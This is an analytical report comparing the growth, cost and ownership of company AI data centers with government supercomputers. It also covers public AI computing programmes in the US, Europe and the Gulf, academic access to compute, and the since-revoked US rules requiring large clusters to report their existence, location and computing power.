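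Abilene ranks second by computing performance. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI total of 2.12 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 and Abilene together, which leaves about 1.01 million for Abilene. El Capitan has about 4% of either site's computing performance, so the gap doesn't depend on Colossus 2 alone.

A data center in these figures may contain more than one AI supercomputer, because Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic, and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so its largest training run may use only part of the site. But even its first cluster of 110,000 chips, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, has more than six times the performance of El Capitan.

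The gap has widened quickly because El Capitan has stayed the same while the company record has kept rising. When El Capitan took first place on the TOP500 in November 2024, it had about 44% of the performance of Colossus, which then had 100,000 H100s. That figure was 22% four months later and is 4% now. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing performance at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (growth of about 3.3 times a year), and companies have held it throughout.

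Power has risen more slowly than computing performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The two rates imply that computing performance per watt improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so most of the growth in performance came from bigger sites.

The largest systems have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. Extrapolating from Colossus, they projected that a leading system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 megawatts of power and $14 billion of hardware in June 2026, and a million H100-equivalents in June 2027. Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026. They had used the growth rate of all leading systems, and noted that the rate for company systems alone would give higher numbers.

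The fall from 22% to 4% may understate the effect on AI training. Pilz and colleagues estimate that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, not counting earlier experiments. By that estimate, a machine with 22% of Colossus's performance could, on paper, have handled the largest training run of early 2025. If that ratio still holds, El Capitan would need to be more than twice as powerful to handle the largest run of late 2026.

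These ratios assume that no government operates a larger machine. The TOP500 only partly supports this assumption, because some public owners never submit their systems. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) gives the national laboratories in China and a University of Illinois center as examples. A government AI machine could also have started up in 2026 without appearing on the list. Even if a government had a machine with twice El Capitan's performance, Colossus 2 would still be more than twelve times as powerful.

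### How a government machine can still lead the TOP500

El Capitan lost first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 to another government machine, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. LineShine was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the ten leading systems had not changed since June. Seven of them are public. The other three are Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, and two systems owned by the Italian energy company Eni, in sixth and eighth.

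LineShine solved the test's 64-bit equations at 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan at 1.809 (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second). The two are about the same size. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, or about 45,000 processors with 304 cores each. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives its theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, slightly lower than El Capitan's 2.821. LineShine ranks higher because it reached 80% of its peak on the test, while El Capitan reached 64%.

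For AI, though, LineShine and El Capitan are far apart. LineShine has only CPUs, without the separate accelerators that speed up low-precision calculations. El Capitan's theoretical 16-bit performance is about 15 times its 64-bit performance. On HPL-MxP, a test that does much of its arithmetic at lower precision, LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast as on the 64-bit test. TOP500 lists LineShine's HPL-MxP result as 7.92 exaflops, which put it fourth.

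About 8,000 H100s would match the theoretical peak of LineShine, the machine that leads the TOP500. Real machines run below their peak, so a fairer equivalent might be 8,000 to 16,000 H100s. Colossus 2 would then have roughly 70 to 140 times LineShine's AI performance. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place does not mean China has the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

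The HPL-MxP ranking also doesn't show which AI systems are largest, because most of the big company systems are missing from it. In November 2025 SoftBank's CHIE-4 ranked fifth, apparently on this test, with a result that TOP500 gives as 3.3 exaflops. That equals the theoretical peak of about 3,300 H100s, and dozens of company sites are far larger.

Microsoft's Eagle shows that a company's TOP500 entry may be a poor guide to its other machines. Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit performance at 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second, equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. In February 2026, Microsoft had about 25 times as much at its Fairwater site in Atlanta alone, according to Epoch AI.

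### Bigger systems, and more of them

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies lead almost entirely because their individual systems are bigger rather than more numerous. In March 2025, company systems had 5.3 times the combined performance of public ones, and the largest company system, Colossus, had 4.5 times the performance of the largest public one, El Capitan. The two sectors were otherwise much alike, with the company total equal to 4.4 systems the size of Colossus and the public total equal to about 3.8 the size of El Capitan.

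The growth rates fit this too, since each sector's total grew about as fast as its leading systems.

The dataset is a poor measure of the number of company systems because the smaller ones are the most likely to be missing. Pilz and colleagues write that large technology companies often build dozens of AI supercomputers, while governments usually build a few for research.

Epoch AI's newer data center records, which rely on satellite images and building permits as well as announcements, included more than 30 company sites with higher performance than El Capitan by early June 2026. Together, these sites had more than 30 times El Capitan's performance. Google alone had about a dozen of them, in places such as Omaha, Columbus and The Dalles.

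ITPro reports that the 96 sites Epoch AI tracked in November totaled 15.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 360 El Capitans. The largest, Colossus 2, has 25 times El Capitan's performance but accounts for only 7% of the total. The average site has less than four times El Capitan's performance, though the average for working sites is higher because some of the 96 are still under construction. Still, most of the companies' lead in total computing power comes from owning many large sites rather than from the few giant ones. In September, when Epoch AI tracked 86 sites, its records covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

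Companies have different reasons for building bigger systems and for building more of them. A large training run benefits from having many chips in one place, while serving users mostly requires enough chips in total, which can be spread over many sites. Unlike a research laboratory, a company that serves millions of customers needs more capacity as their number grows, even if it never trains a larger model.

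### Where the companies' money comes from

Pilz and colleagues attribute the companies' faster growth to a feedback loop. In the early 2020s, models such as GPT-3 and products such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, showed that AI could have commercial uses. Investors put in more money, companies bought more chips, and the larger systems produced better models. The better models attracted more users, which brought in more investment.

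Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware tally made after their first-quarter results (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The government supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan cost $600 million each, which the four companies together would spend in about seven hours at the 2026 rate.

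This comparison is rough because capital spending covers buildings, land and equipment of every kind, including things unrelated to AI. The best comparison would be with what all governments together spend on supercomputers in a year, but Pilz and colleagues say only that such budgets have risen slowly. Still, governments would have to spend far more to change the result much. Ten El Capitans a year would cost $6 billion, less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending.

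Spending figures give the same impression. Epoch AI says worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. It also reports that US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier 0.7%.

A company can use the rent from one supercomputer to help pay for the next, as SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows. Before operating costs, 29 months of Anthropic's $1.25 billion monthly payments would cover the estimated cost of Colossus 2, and two weeks of payments would cover the cost of El Capitan. The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, work that brings in no rent.

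AI revenue did not pay for all of these machines, though. xAI built the original Colossus long before Anthropic began renting it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom and could use that income to build data centers. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of those four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need savings or outside money to cover part of it. An Epoch AI case study still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

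So the loop depends on expected returns as much as on actual ones. If investors lost confidence, companies might build much less, and the gap could stop widening even if public spending stayed the same. It would not close quickly, because companies would still have their existing chips.

The sites that most exceed El Capitan belong to companies with a lot of money and unrestricted access to NVIDIA's latest chips or good chips of their own. Private ownership alone isn't enough to produce systems this large. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build and plenty of customers, but American export controls keep the best chips from them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 78,000 H100s, which is less than twice El Capitan's and about 7% of Colossus 2's. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000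 H100s in early 2026.

### Why public systems grew more slowly

Governments' share fell because the combined performance of company systems grew faster than that of government systems, not because governments withdrew from supercomputing. The combined performance of government systems grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, a rate that would increase it 34-fold in six years.

This was also fast by the standards of older supercomputers. Benhari and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the 64-bit performance of the top machine on the TOP500 grew by a factor of about 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. The two rates are not directly comparable, because they measure different number formats and AI chips improved faster than ordinary processors. But they give no evidence that public laboratories slowed down as companies sped up.

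Once chips have improved enough, a government laboratory can buy a much faster machine without a bigger budget. Frontier, which was running by June 2022, and El Capitan, which was running by November 2024, each cost $600 million, but El Capitan has three times the 16-bit performance, mostly because its chips are better. Colossus had better chips as well, but xAI also spent several billion dollars more on them.

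Public budgets also grew, but more slowly than private ones. Summit cost about $200 million, and Frontier later cost about three times as much. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of leading public systems rose by about 38% a year when performance is measured in each machine's fastest number format. They estimate that the cost of private systems roughly doubled every year. Over six years, the public rate multiplies the cost by about seven, while the private rate multiplies it by more than 70.

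A rich country could afford the $36 billion that Colossus 2 cost. At El Capitan's ratio of price to performance, an equally powerful machine would cost only about $15 billion. But a government laboratory has to justify a machine by the needs of a scientific or military programme, which do not grow with demand for chatbots, while a company can justify one by the revenue it hopes to earn from it. Both have spending limits, but companies' limits rose much faster in the 2020s.

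The gap also widens because companies keep extending their sites while the top machines on the TOP500 change little. Frontier has been in service since 2022 and was still third on the list in November 2026. The rest of the top ten had not changed since June either, and ITPro notes that none of the machines had gained performance. At Colossus 2, by contrast, workers began clearing land next to the existing building in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October, the second cluster by April 2026, and the expansion to 440,000 by June. Epoch AI expects a third building to bring the total to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval faster there.

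A public laboratory that installs one large machine and keeps it for years falls further behind with each of these extensions, even if it started with the best chips available. The gap narrows suddenly when the laboratory replaces the machine, then widens again. The present 25-to-1 ratio is partly due to El Capitan being two years old. If its 45,000 chips were as fast as those in Colossus 2, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. The remaining gap exists because Colossus 2 has more chips, so replacing El Capitan with a new machine of the same size would not close it.

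### Scientific machines and scarce chips

Being designed for science greatly limits the AI performance of LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, which have no AI chips. It limited Summit and Sierra less, because their V100 GPUs put them among the best AI machines of their time even though they had to serve many scientific fields.

This explanation does not work for El Capitan. Its chips handle 64-bit simulations well, but each also has about the same 16-bit peak as an H100, so replacing all 45,000 with H100s would barely change its place in a ranking of AI supercomputers. The software for AMD chips may make El Capitan less useful for training than its peak suggests, as SemiAnalysis found for the related MI300X. That would widen the practical gap, but for a reason unrelated to 64-bit arithmetic.

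A newer problem for public laboratories is that companies are buying so much of the available hardware. Only 27 new systems joined the TOP500 in November 2026, down from 45 a year earlier and the fewest since the list began in 1993. The combined 64-bit performance of all 500 machines rose by only 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Over roughly the same period, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, based on the trend Epoch AI reported in February.

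ITPro reports that the TOP500's organisers blame the AI boom for the low number of new systems, because memory and other components have become hard to get while hyperscalers dominate the market. A laboratory with a fixed budget is in a weak position when prices rise or suppliers put their biggest customers first. The shortage cannot have caused the original shift, because company systems had been growing faster since at least 2019, but it may be making the gap harder to close. The growth rate of 1.8 times a year for public systems comes from data that end in March 2025, and the low number of new entries is a reason to doubt that they have kept up that rate since.

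The company record is due to rise again. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. That would be 84 times the performance of El Capitan, so a government machine would need more than three times El Capitan's performance to keep the ratio at 25 to 1.

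## What are governments building now, and who owns it?

Governments are ordering AI supercomputers again, but few of the largest systems they have announced would belong to a government outright. The main new government machines already running have about 4,000 to 24,000 AI chips each. The plans for 100,000 chips or more rely on private investors, technology companies, or state-controlled companies.

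The table lists the main programmes as of November 2026. The last column uses the labels from Pilz and colleagues' dataset, where "mixed" means joint ownership or a company project with more than 25% government funding.

| System | Status | Who pays | Owner | Operator | Who gets computing time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge (over 4,000 chips) | Running | US government and AMD | Not stated | Oak Ridge | Half Genesis Mission projects, half AMD and paying customers | Public or mixed |
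| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Due in 2028 | US government | US government | Oak Ridge | Scientists | Public |
| Equinox and Solstice, Argonne (110,000 chips) | Planned | Government and companies, split not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Genesis Mission scientists | Unclear |
| National Genesis Mission center, Argonne (100,000 chips) | Seeking investors | Mostly private investors | Undecided | Undecided | Scientists, and partners that reserve capacity | Probably private |
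| Amazon's government cloud (1.3 gigawatts) | Announced | Amazon, which charges agencies for use | Amazon | Amazon | US government agencies | Private |
| JUPITER, Germany (about 24,000 chips) | Running | EU and German governments | EuroHPC, an EU body | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | European researchers | Public |
| EU AI gigafactories (about 100,000 chips each) | Planned | Companies and governments | Undecided | Undecided | Companies and researchers | Probably mixed |
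| Isambard-AI, UK (about 5,400 chips) | Running | UK government | Public bodies | University of Bristol | UK researchers | Public |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia (500 megawatts) | Planned | Humain and partners | Humain, a state-controlled company | Humain | Not stated | Mixed |
| Abu Dhabi campus (5 gigawatts) | Planned | G42 and American partners | Emirati and American owners | G42 and American companies | G42 and American companies | Mixed |

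### Lux and Discovery

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The mission's first dedicated supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026. That was several months later than planned, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) had given a date of early 2026.

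Lux has just over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X GPUs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates the machine for the department, gives its peak speed as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or a little under a quarter of El Capitan's performance and about 1% of Colossus 2's.

Unlike in a usual government purchase, AMD shares the cost of Lux and gets computing time in return. The department expects deals like this to cut the time it takes to set up a supercomputer from years to months. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight GPUs and a node-hour is one hour's use of it. Half of these go to Genesis projects. AMD uses part of the other half for development and testing and offers the rest to paying public or private partners. Each partner has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough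 to run 40 servers continuously. Ten purchases of that size would use up AMD's half for a year.

Lux's investors and operator are known from published accounts of the deal, but its legal owner is not, so it is uncertain whether Lux should be classed as public, mixed or private. If the government owns the whole machine, Lux is public no matter how much AMD contributed. If AMD owns part of it, Lux is mixed. It would be private only if AMD owned all of it and the government had paid no more than a quarter of the cost.

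Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such machines, understands that AMD buys its time from the laboratory on some sort of cost-recovery basis, though he doesn't present this as confirmed. That would make AMD a customer and suggest that the government is the owner. In October 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) said Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but Lockwood notes that by about early 2026 descriptions of Lux no longer mentioned Oracle.

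Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, is a conventional purchase. The department chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) through competitive procurement to build it with AMD chips, and expects it to far outperform Frontier. A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages Oak Ridge for the government, but it operates the laboratory's machines without owning them, so Discovery should count as public. The department says public and private investment in Lux and Discovery totals more than $1 billion, but doesn't give the split.

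### Argonne's search for $6 billion

The largest American plans for scientific AI are at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* described two systems there: Equinox, with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. If these chips match the average chip in Colossus 2, which has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, Solstice would match about 250,000 H100s. That is more than five times El Capitan's performance, but less than a quarter of Colossus 2's.

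Equinox is behind schedule. The department said construction would begin immediately, and Verdict reported that Argonne expected the machine to be running in the first half of 2026. But in mid-2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in planning.

Solstice's ownership is even less clear than Lux's. Verdict describes a public-private partnership in which companies contribute uses for the machine. Lockwood writes in his notes that he can't tell who is paying for Solstice or exactly what research it is meant for.

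In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how it might build and finance a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) gives the planned size as 100,000 GPUs, with NVIDIA as the main supplier. The size, site and supplier match Solstice's, so this may be the same project in a new form.

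Argonne hopes to build most of the center without taxpayers' money. It estimates that the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). That is ten times what El Capitan cost. Argonne is looking for one or more infrastructure companies as long-term partners, and for organisations that might use, sponsor or reserve part of the capacity.

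If one of those companies raises the money and keeps ownership of the chips, the center will probably count as private, even though it will be on a national laboratory's land and serve science. American scientists could therefore get their largest AI supercomputer without the public share increasing.

Private financing also affects who can use the machine. Investors who put up $6 billion will want to earn it back, presumably by selling capacity to organisations that reserve it, which may leave little for scientists who can't pay. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, raised this concern in its reply to Argonne. It asked for a tier that academics and students can afford, including those at less well-funded institutions, and for regional groups to be allowed to reserve capacity together. It also asked Argonne to plan user accounts, training and support staff along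 with the hardware, because a complicated application process can keep researchers from using the machine.

The Department of Energy also plans to work with private developers to put AI data centers and power plants on its land, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Those machines would count as private too because, as at Abilene, the label doesn't depend on who owns the land.

### A cloud for government only

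Amazon has the biggest single plan to supply computing power to the US government. Maruccia reports in *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud* that the company intends to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for US agencies. The new data centers would extend three existing services, two for classified work and one for less sensitive government data. Amazon expected to break ground in 2026.

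This capacity would equal about 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 35 El Capitans, if it matched Colossus 2's performance per watt. The comparison is generous, because Amazon will spread the capacity over several regions and may use some of it for ordinary servers. Even a third of that would far exceed what the national laboratories own.

Amazon pays for, owns and operates the buildings and chips, and government agencies pay to use them. The dataset therefore counts all of this capacity as private, although no private customer can use it. If the dataset classified systems by user instead of owner, Amazon's plan would be the largest increase in public computing power on record.

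Agencies that rent aren't left with an aging machine, since Amazon can keep adding newer chips, and they don't need billions of dollars up front. But they have no machine to keep if their budget is cut, and they depend on the supplier's choice of hardware. Amazon wants agencies to use its own Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

Europe's largest public machine is more conventional. In November 2025, JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, became the continent's first exascale system, exceeding one exaflop on the TOP500's test (StorageNewsletter, *SC25*, 2025). It was still fifth on the list a year later (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026).

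JUPITER has about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation, so it has a little over half of El Capitan's 16-bit performance. The European Union paid half of the roughly €500 million cost through its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the other half. EuroHPC owns the machine, the public research centre at Jülich operates it, and European and German public programmes allocate its computing time.

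JUPITER is a large addition by European standards. In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues had found only about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the whole EU, counting both public and private systems.

The EU is also paying for a series of smaller AI machines, including HammerHAI in Stuttgart. HPE, the manufacturer, says HammerHAI will cost €55 million ($64.8 million), funded by EuroHPC, the German federal research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. It will serve researchers and companies, including start-ups that now rent from commercial clouds.

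The European Commission's AI gigafactories would be far larger. In 2025, the Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and it wants companies to invest alongside the EU and national governments. Each would be a little like Argonne's center, but Europe plans to put in more public money from the start. A company-led gigafactory will count as mixed if public money covers more than 25% of its cost.

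In the United Kingdom, the AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on public machines, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government paid for Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol operates it. It has about 5,400 GH200 chips and about an eighth of El Capitan's 16-bit performance. The government wants the whole resource to have 20 times its 2025 capacity by 2030, which requires growth by a factor of 1.8 a year. The world's public systems grew at the same rate between 2019 and 2025 and still lost most of their share of the world total.

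### When a state owns the company

Humain is a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so its machines count as both company-owned and government-owned. Epoch AI codes its planned data centers as mixed. They would start with 18,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips and reach up to 500 megawatts, with the performance of perhaps 1.5 million H100s, by about 2030.

Epoch AI also classifies a campus in Abu Dhabi as mixed. It is being built by several American companies and G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government and investment from one of its state funds. The table lists the full 5-gigawatt campus at 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much AI computing power as the world's chip manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Both estimates are very rough, since Epoch AI calculated them from the announced power and a guessed completion date.

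These judgements are hard to apply consistently. The table lists OpenAI's Stargate programme as the owner of a 1-gigawatt part of the Abu Dhabi campus, but codes that part as mixed. It also codes a planned 1-gigawatt campus in France as mixed, after France and the UAE announced that they would invest billions in it. But it codes a 1.5-gigawatt project by the Saudi company DataVolt as private, although DataVolt signed the agreement for it with Neom, a development that the Saudi wealth fund owns.

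Whether to count the machines of state-controlled companies such as Humain as government-owned or company-owned depends on what the ownership figures are for. If the figures are used to track who can decide what a machine does, these companies belong with governments, since the state can replace their managers. If they are used to track whether machines serve public research or paying customers, Humain is more like Amazon than Oak Ridge.

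Counting Humain and the Abu Dhabi campus as public instead of mixed would not change the private share, because mixed systems are already excluded from it and neither project was running in March 2025. But it could later raise the public share by a lot. Humain's full planned performance alone is about nine times that of all the public systems in the 2025 data combined.

China matters more for the existing figures. The central government controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which all run large AI data centers. Chinese cities and provinces have also set up computing centers, often through local state-owned companies or together with technology firms. Under a literal reading of the rule, a state telecoms company's machine is private, a city's own center is public, and many joint projects fall in between.

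An exact correction would require sorting the Chinese systems one by one, but China's share of the total limits its size. China had about 15% of the recorded performance in March 2025. If every Chinese company system were counted as public, including those of private firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the worldwide private share would fall by at most 15 points, from 80% to 65%. Also counting the whole mixed class as public would raise the public share to 35% at most. The true correction must be smaller, because some Chinese systems are already classed as public and many others belong to private companies.

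The same extreme recoding hardly affects the overall shift. In 2019 China had about 20% of recorded performance, so the private share would have been at least about 20% instead of nearly 40%. It would then have risen by 45 points to reach 65%, compared with 40 points without recoding. The years in between are less certain because China's recorded share reached about 40% at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether that peak was real. If it was, the private share in those years depends quite heavily on which Chinese owners are counted as companies.

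Chip sales give a tighter limit for recent years, with governments' share at no more than 22% at the end of 2025. That limit already allows for state-controlled companies, because it counts every chip in China and the Gulf as government-owned unless one of the seven big American owners holds it.

### What university researchers can use

Academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to a 2024 paper by Besiroglu and others that Pilz and colleagues cite. This is a longer period than the ownership data cover.

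Ownership of supercomputers can't be the whole explanation. Public bodies still owned about 60% of recorded performance in 2019, seven years into that period. But they had bought machines like Summit for many fields of science, so no AI group could expect to have one to itself for months. Companies gave their AI teams far more concentrated use of their machines. They also hired many academic researchers, which would have reduced universities' share even if universities had had enough chips.

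The loss matters especially for research on the largest models. Academics have traditionally examined and criticised AI systems from outside the companies that make them. Pilz and colleagues point out that researchers who can't afford to rent thousands of chips have to work with smaller, less powerful models. Findings from those models may not hold for the ones companies sell.

Public schemes give researchers free computing time, but not much per project. The Genesis half of Lux provides 1.75 million node-hours a year, equivalent to about 1,600 GPUs running continuously. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the mission's first funding round covered 278 projects. If they all shared Lux equally, each would have about six GPUs. A few projects will get much more than that and many will use none of it, and researchers can also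 apply for time on older machines such as Frontier. Still, Lux is suited to hundreds of medium-sized studies, and training a single large model on it would displace most of them.

Universities can also buy time on Lux's paid half, but most cannot afford the minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Companies also donate computing credits, which researchers can spend only on the donor's machines. Microsoft has promised the Genesis Mission $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, plus $20 million for engineering and support. Burt calls the total "a mere drop in the bucket".

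National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several cloud providers, planned to donate $100 million in credits, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3. The company also promises each public-sector user $100 in credits. The report says big providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI developers, which leaves small laboratories struggling to find any capacity.

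At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per H100, Microsoft's credits pay for about 600 H100s over three years, and National Compute's pay for about 4,600 over one year. National Compute's donation would be transformative for one research group, but divided among 278 projects it comes to about 16 chips each.

Researchers can use credits at once, without waiting for a new supercomputer to be built. But a university that has spent its credits owns nothing it can use the following year. Credits also don't raise the public share, and they add a little to the demand for company-owned chips.

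### How fast public capacity would have to grow

Public-sector capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year until 2025. If company capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, public-sector capacity will have to grow just as fast to keep its share.

To gain share, it has to grow faster than companies do. Take a public share of 15% of the two sectors' combined total, leaving out mixed systems. The public sector then has 15/85, or 0.176, of what companies have. At a share of 30% it would have 30/70, or 0.429. The ratio has to rise by a factor of 2.43, and spread over four years that is 2.43^(1/4), or about 1.25 a year. Public capacity would therefore have to grow by a factor of:

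2.7 × 1.25 ≈ 3.4 a year

The next table gives the result of several growth rates over four years, in each case with companies growing 2.7 times a year.

| Public growth per year | Public capacity after four years | Public share after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 10 times the starting level | 3% |
| 2.7 times | 53 times | 15% |
| 3.0 times | 81 times | 21% |
| 3.4 times | about 130 times | 30% |
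| 4.2 times | about 300 times | 50% |

If the public sector kept growing at its past rate, its capacity would increase tenfold in four years, but its share would still fall from 15% to 3%. This projection may assume too low a growth rate for companies, since total sales of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If company capacity triples each year, public capacity would have to multiply by about 3.7 each year to double the public share in four years.

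The programmes in the first table fall far short of this pace. In March 2025 the recorded public systems had the combined performance of about 167,000 H100s. To keep up with company systems, whose combined performance was growing 2.7 times a year, they would have needed to add the equivalent of about 700,000 more by November 2026. Lux, JUPITER and Isambard-AI together added about 40,000. Other new public machines add to that, though LineShine contributes only about 8,000. Even if Equinox and Solstice were finished and the government owned them, their 275,000 would be less than half of what was needed.

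The gap in money is just as large. Raising the public share to 30% by early 2029 would take public systems equivalent to about 21 million H100s, or nearly 500 El Capitans. At El Capitan's price of $600 million, they would cost about $290 billion. But Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At the prices this implies for 2029, the systems would cost closer to $100 billion, excluding buildings and power. Keeping the share at 15% would cost about $40 billion on the same assumptions.

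The White House says federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission exceed $5 billion, and much of that pays for research rather than machines. If all $5 billion went to hardware at those 2029 prices, it would buy about an eighth of the capacity needed to maintain the share. Amazon's $50 billion is in the range needed, but Amazon would own the machines.

A government may have good reason not to pursue a share of AI computing power, since its laboratories don't have millions of customers to serve. For research on large models, it matters more whether a public machine can train or run models close to the current ones. With 250,000 H100-equivalents, Solstice would be more powerful than Colossus was when it led the world in March 2025. If Argonne had been able to open Solstice in 2026, scientists would have had it less than two years after Colossus held that lead. But at a growth rate of 2.7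 times a year, each further year of delay cuts its relative size to little more than a third of what it was.

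## What can governments still see of the largest systems?

The US Department of Energy has direct knowledge of El Capitan because it commissioned and paid for the machine, and its laboratory decides who uses it and can check what they run. For Colossus 2, which has 25 times the performance, the department has to rely on company announcements, filings for investors, building permits, satellite images and any reports that the law requires.

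These sources clearly show that a very large site exists, because it covers a lot of land and needs a great deal of cooling. They also allow a fair estimate of its computing power. They show almost nothing about what the chips are doing, and the reporting rules in force in the United States and the European Union reveal only small parts of this activity.

### The American attempt at compulsory reporting

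In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers of the most capable models had a separate duty to report part of the workload, namely the models they were training or planned to train. They also had to report who held each model's weights (the numbers that training produces), how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests.

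Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

- All its machines were in a single data center.
- Network links of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines in the cluster.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The networking condition excludes a warehouse of unconnected servers, which could not train one model together. Pilz and colleagues could not apply such a condition, but a government with legal authority can ask owners about their networks.

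For models, the threshold was 10^26 operations over all of training. A cluster that just met the definition, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 29 days to train a model of that size (10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds).

Commerce collected the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It sent a mandatory survey to model developers in January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would email a notice each quarter, including their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop.

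The proposed rule dropped the single-data-center condition and raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. Owners would no longer be able to stay below the threshold by spreading connected chips over several data centers.

What the government learned would have depended largely on the bureau's questions. The rule requires them to cover several topics, all about models: training, weights, safety tests and other risks. The required topics do not include a cluster's location or computing power, which the executive order explicitly lists, but the bureau was free to ask about them.

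The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Which machines the threshold would have covered

Neither text specifies a number format. Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 50,500 in 8-bit.

| System | 16-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
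| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10^19 (below) | 8.8 × 10^19 (below) |
| Colossus in late 2024, with 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10^19 (just below) | 1.98 × 10^20 (above) |
| Colossus in March 2025 | 1.98 × 10^20 (above) | 3.96 × 10^20 (above) |
| One of the eight buildings at Abilene in 2026 | 1.3 × 10^20 (above) | 2.5 × 10^20 (above) |

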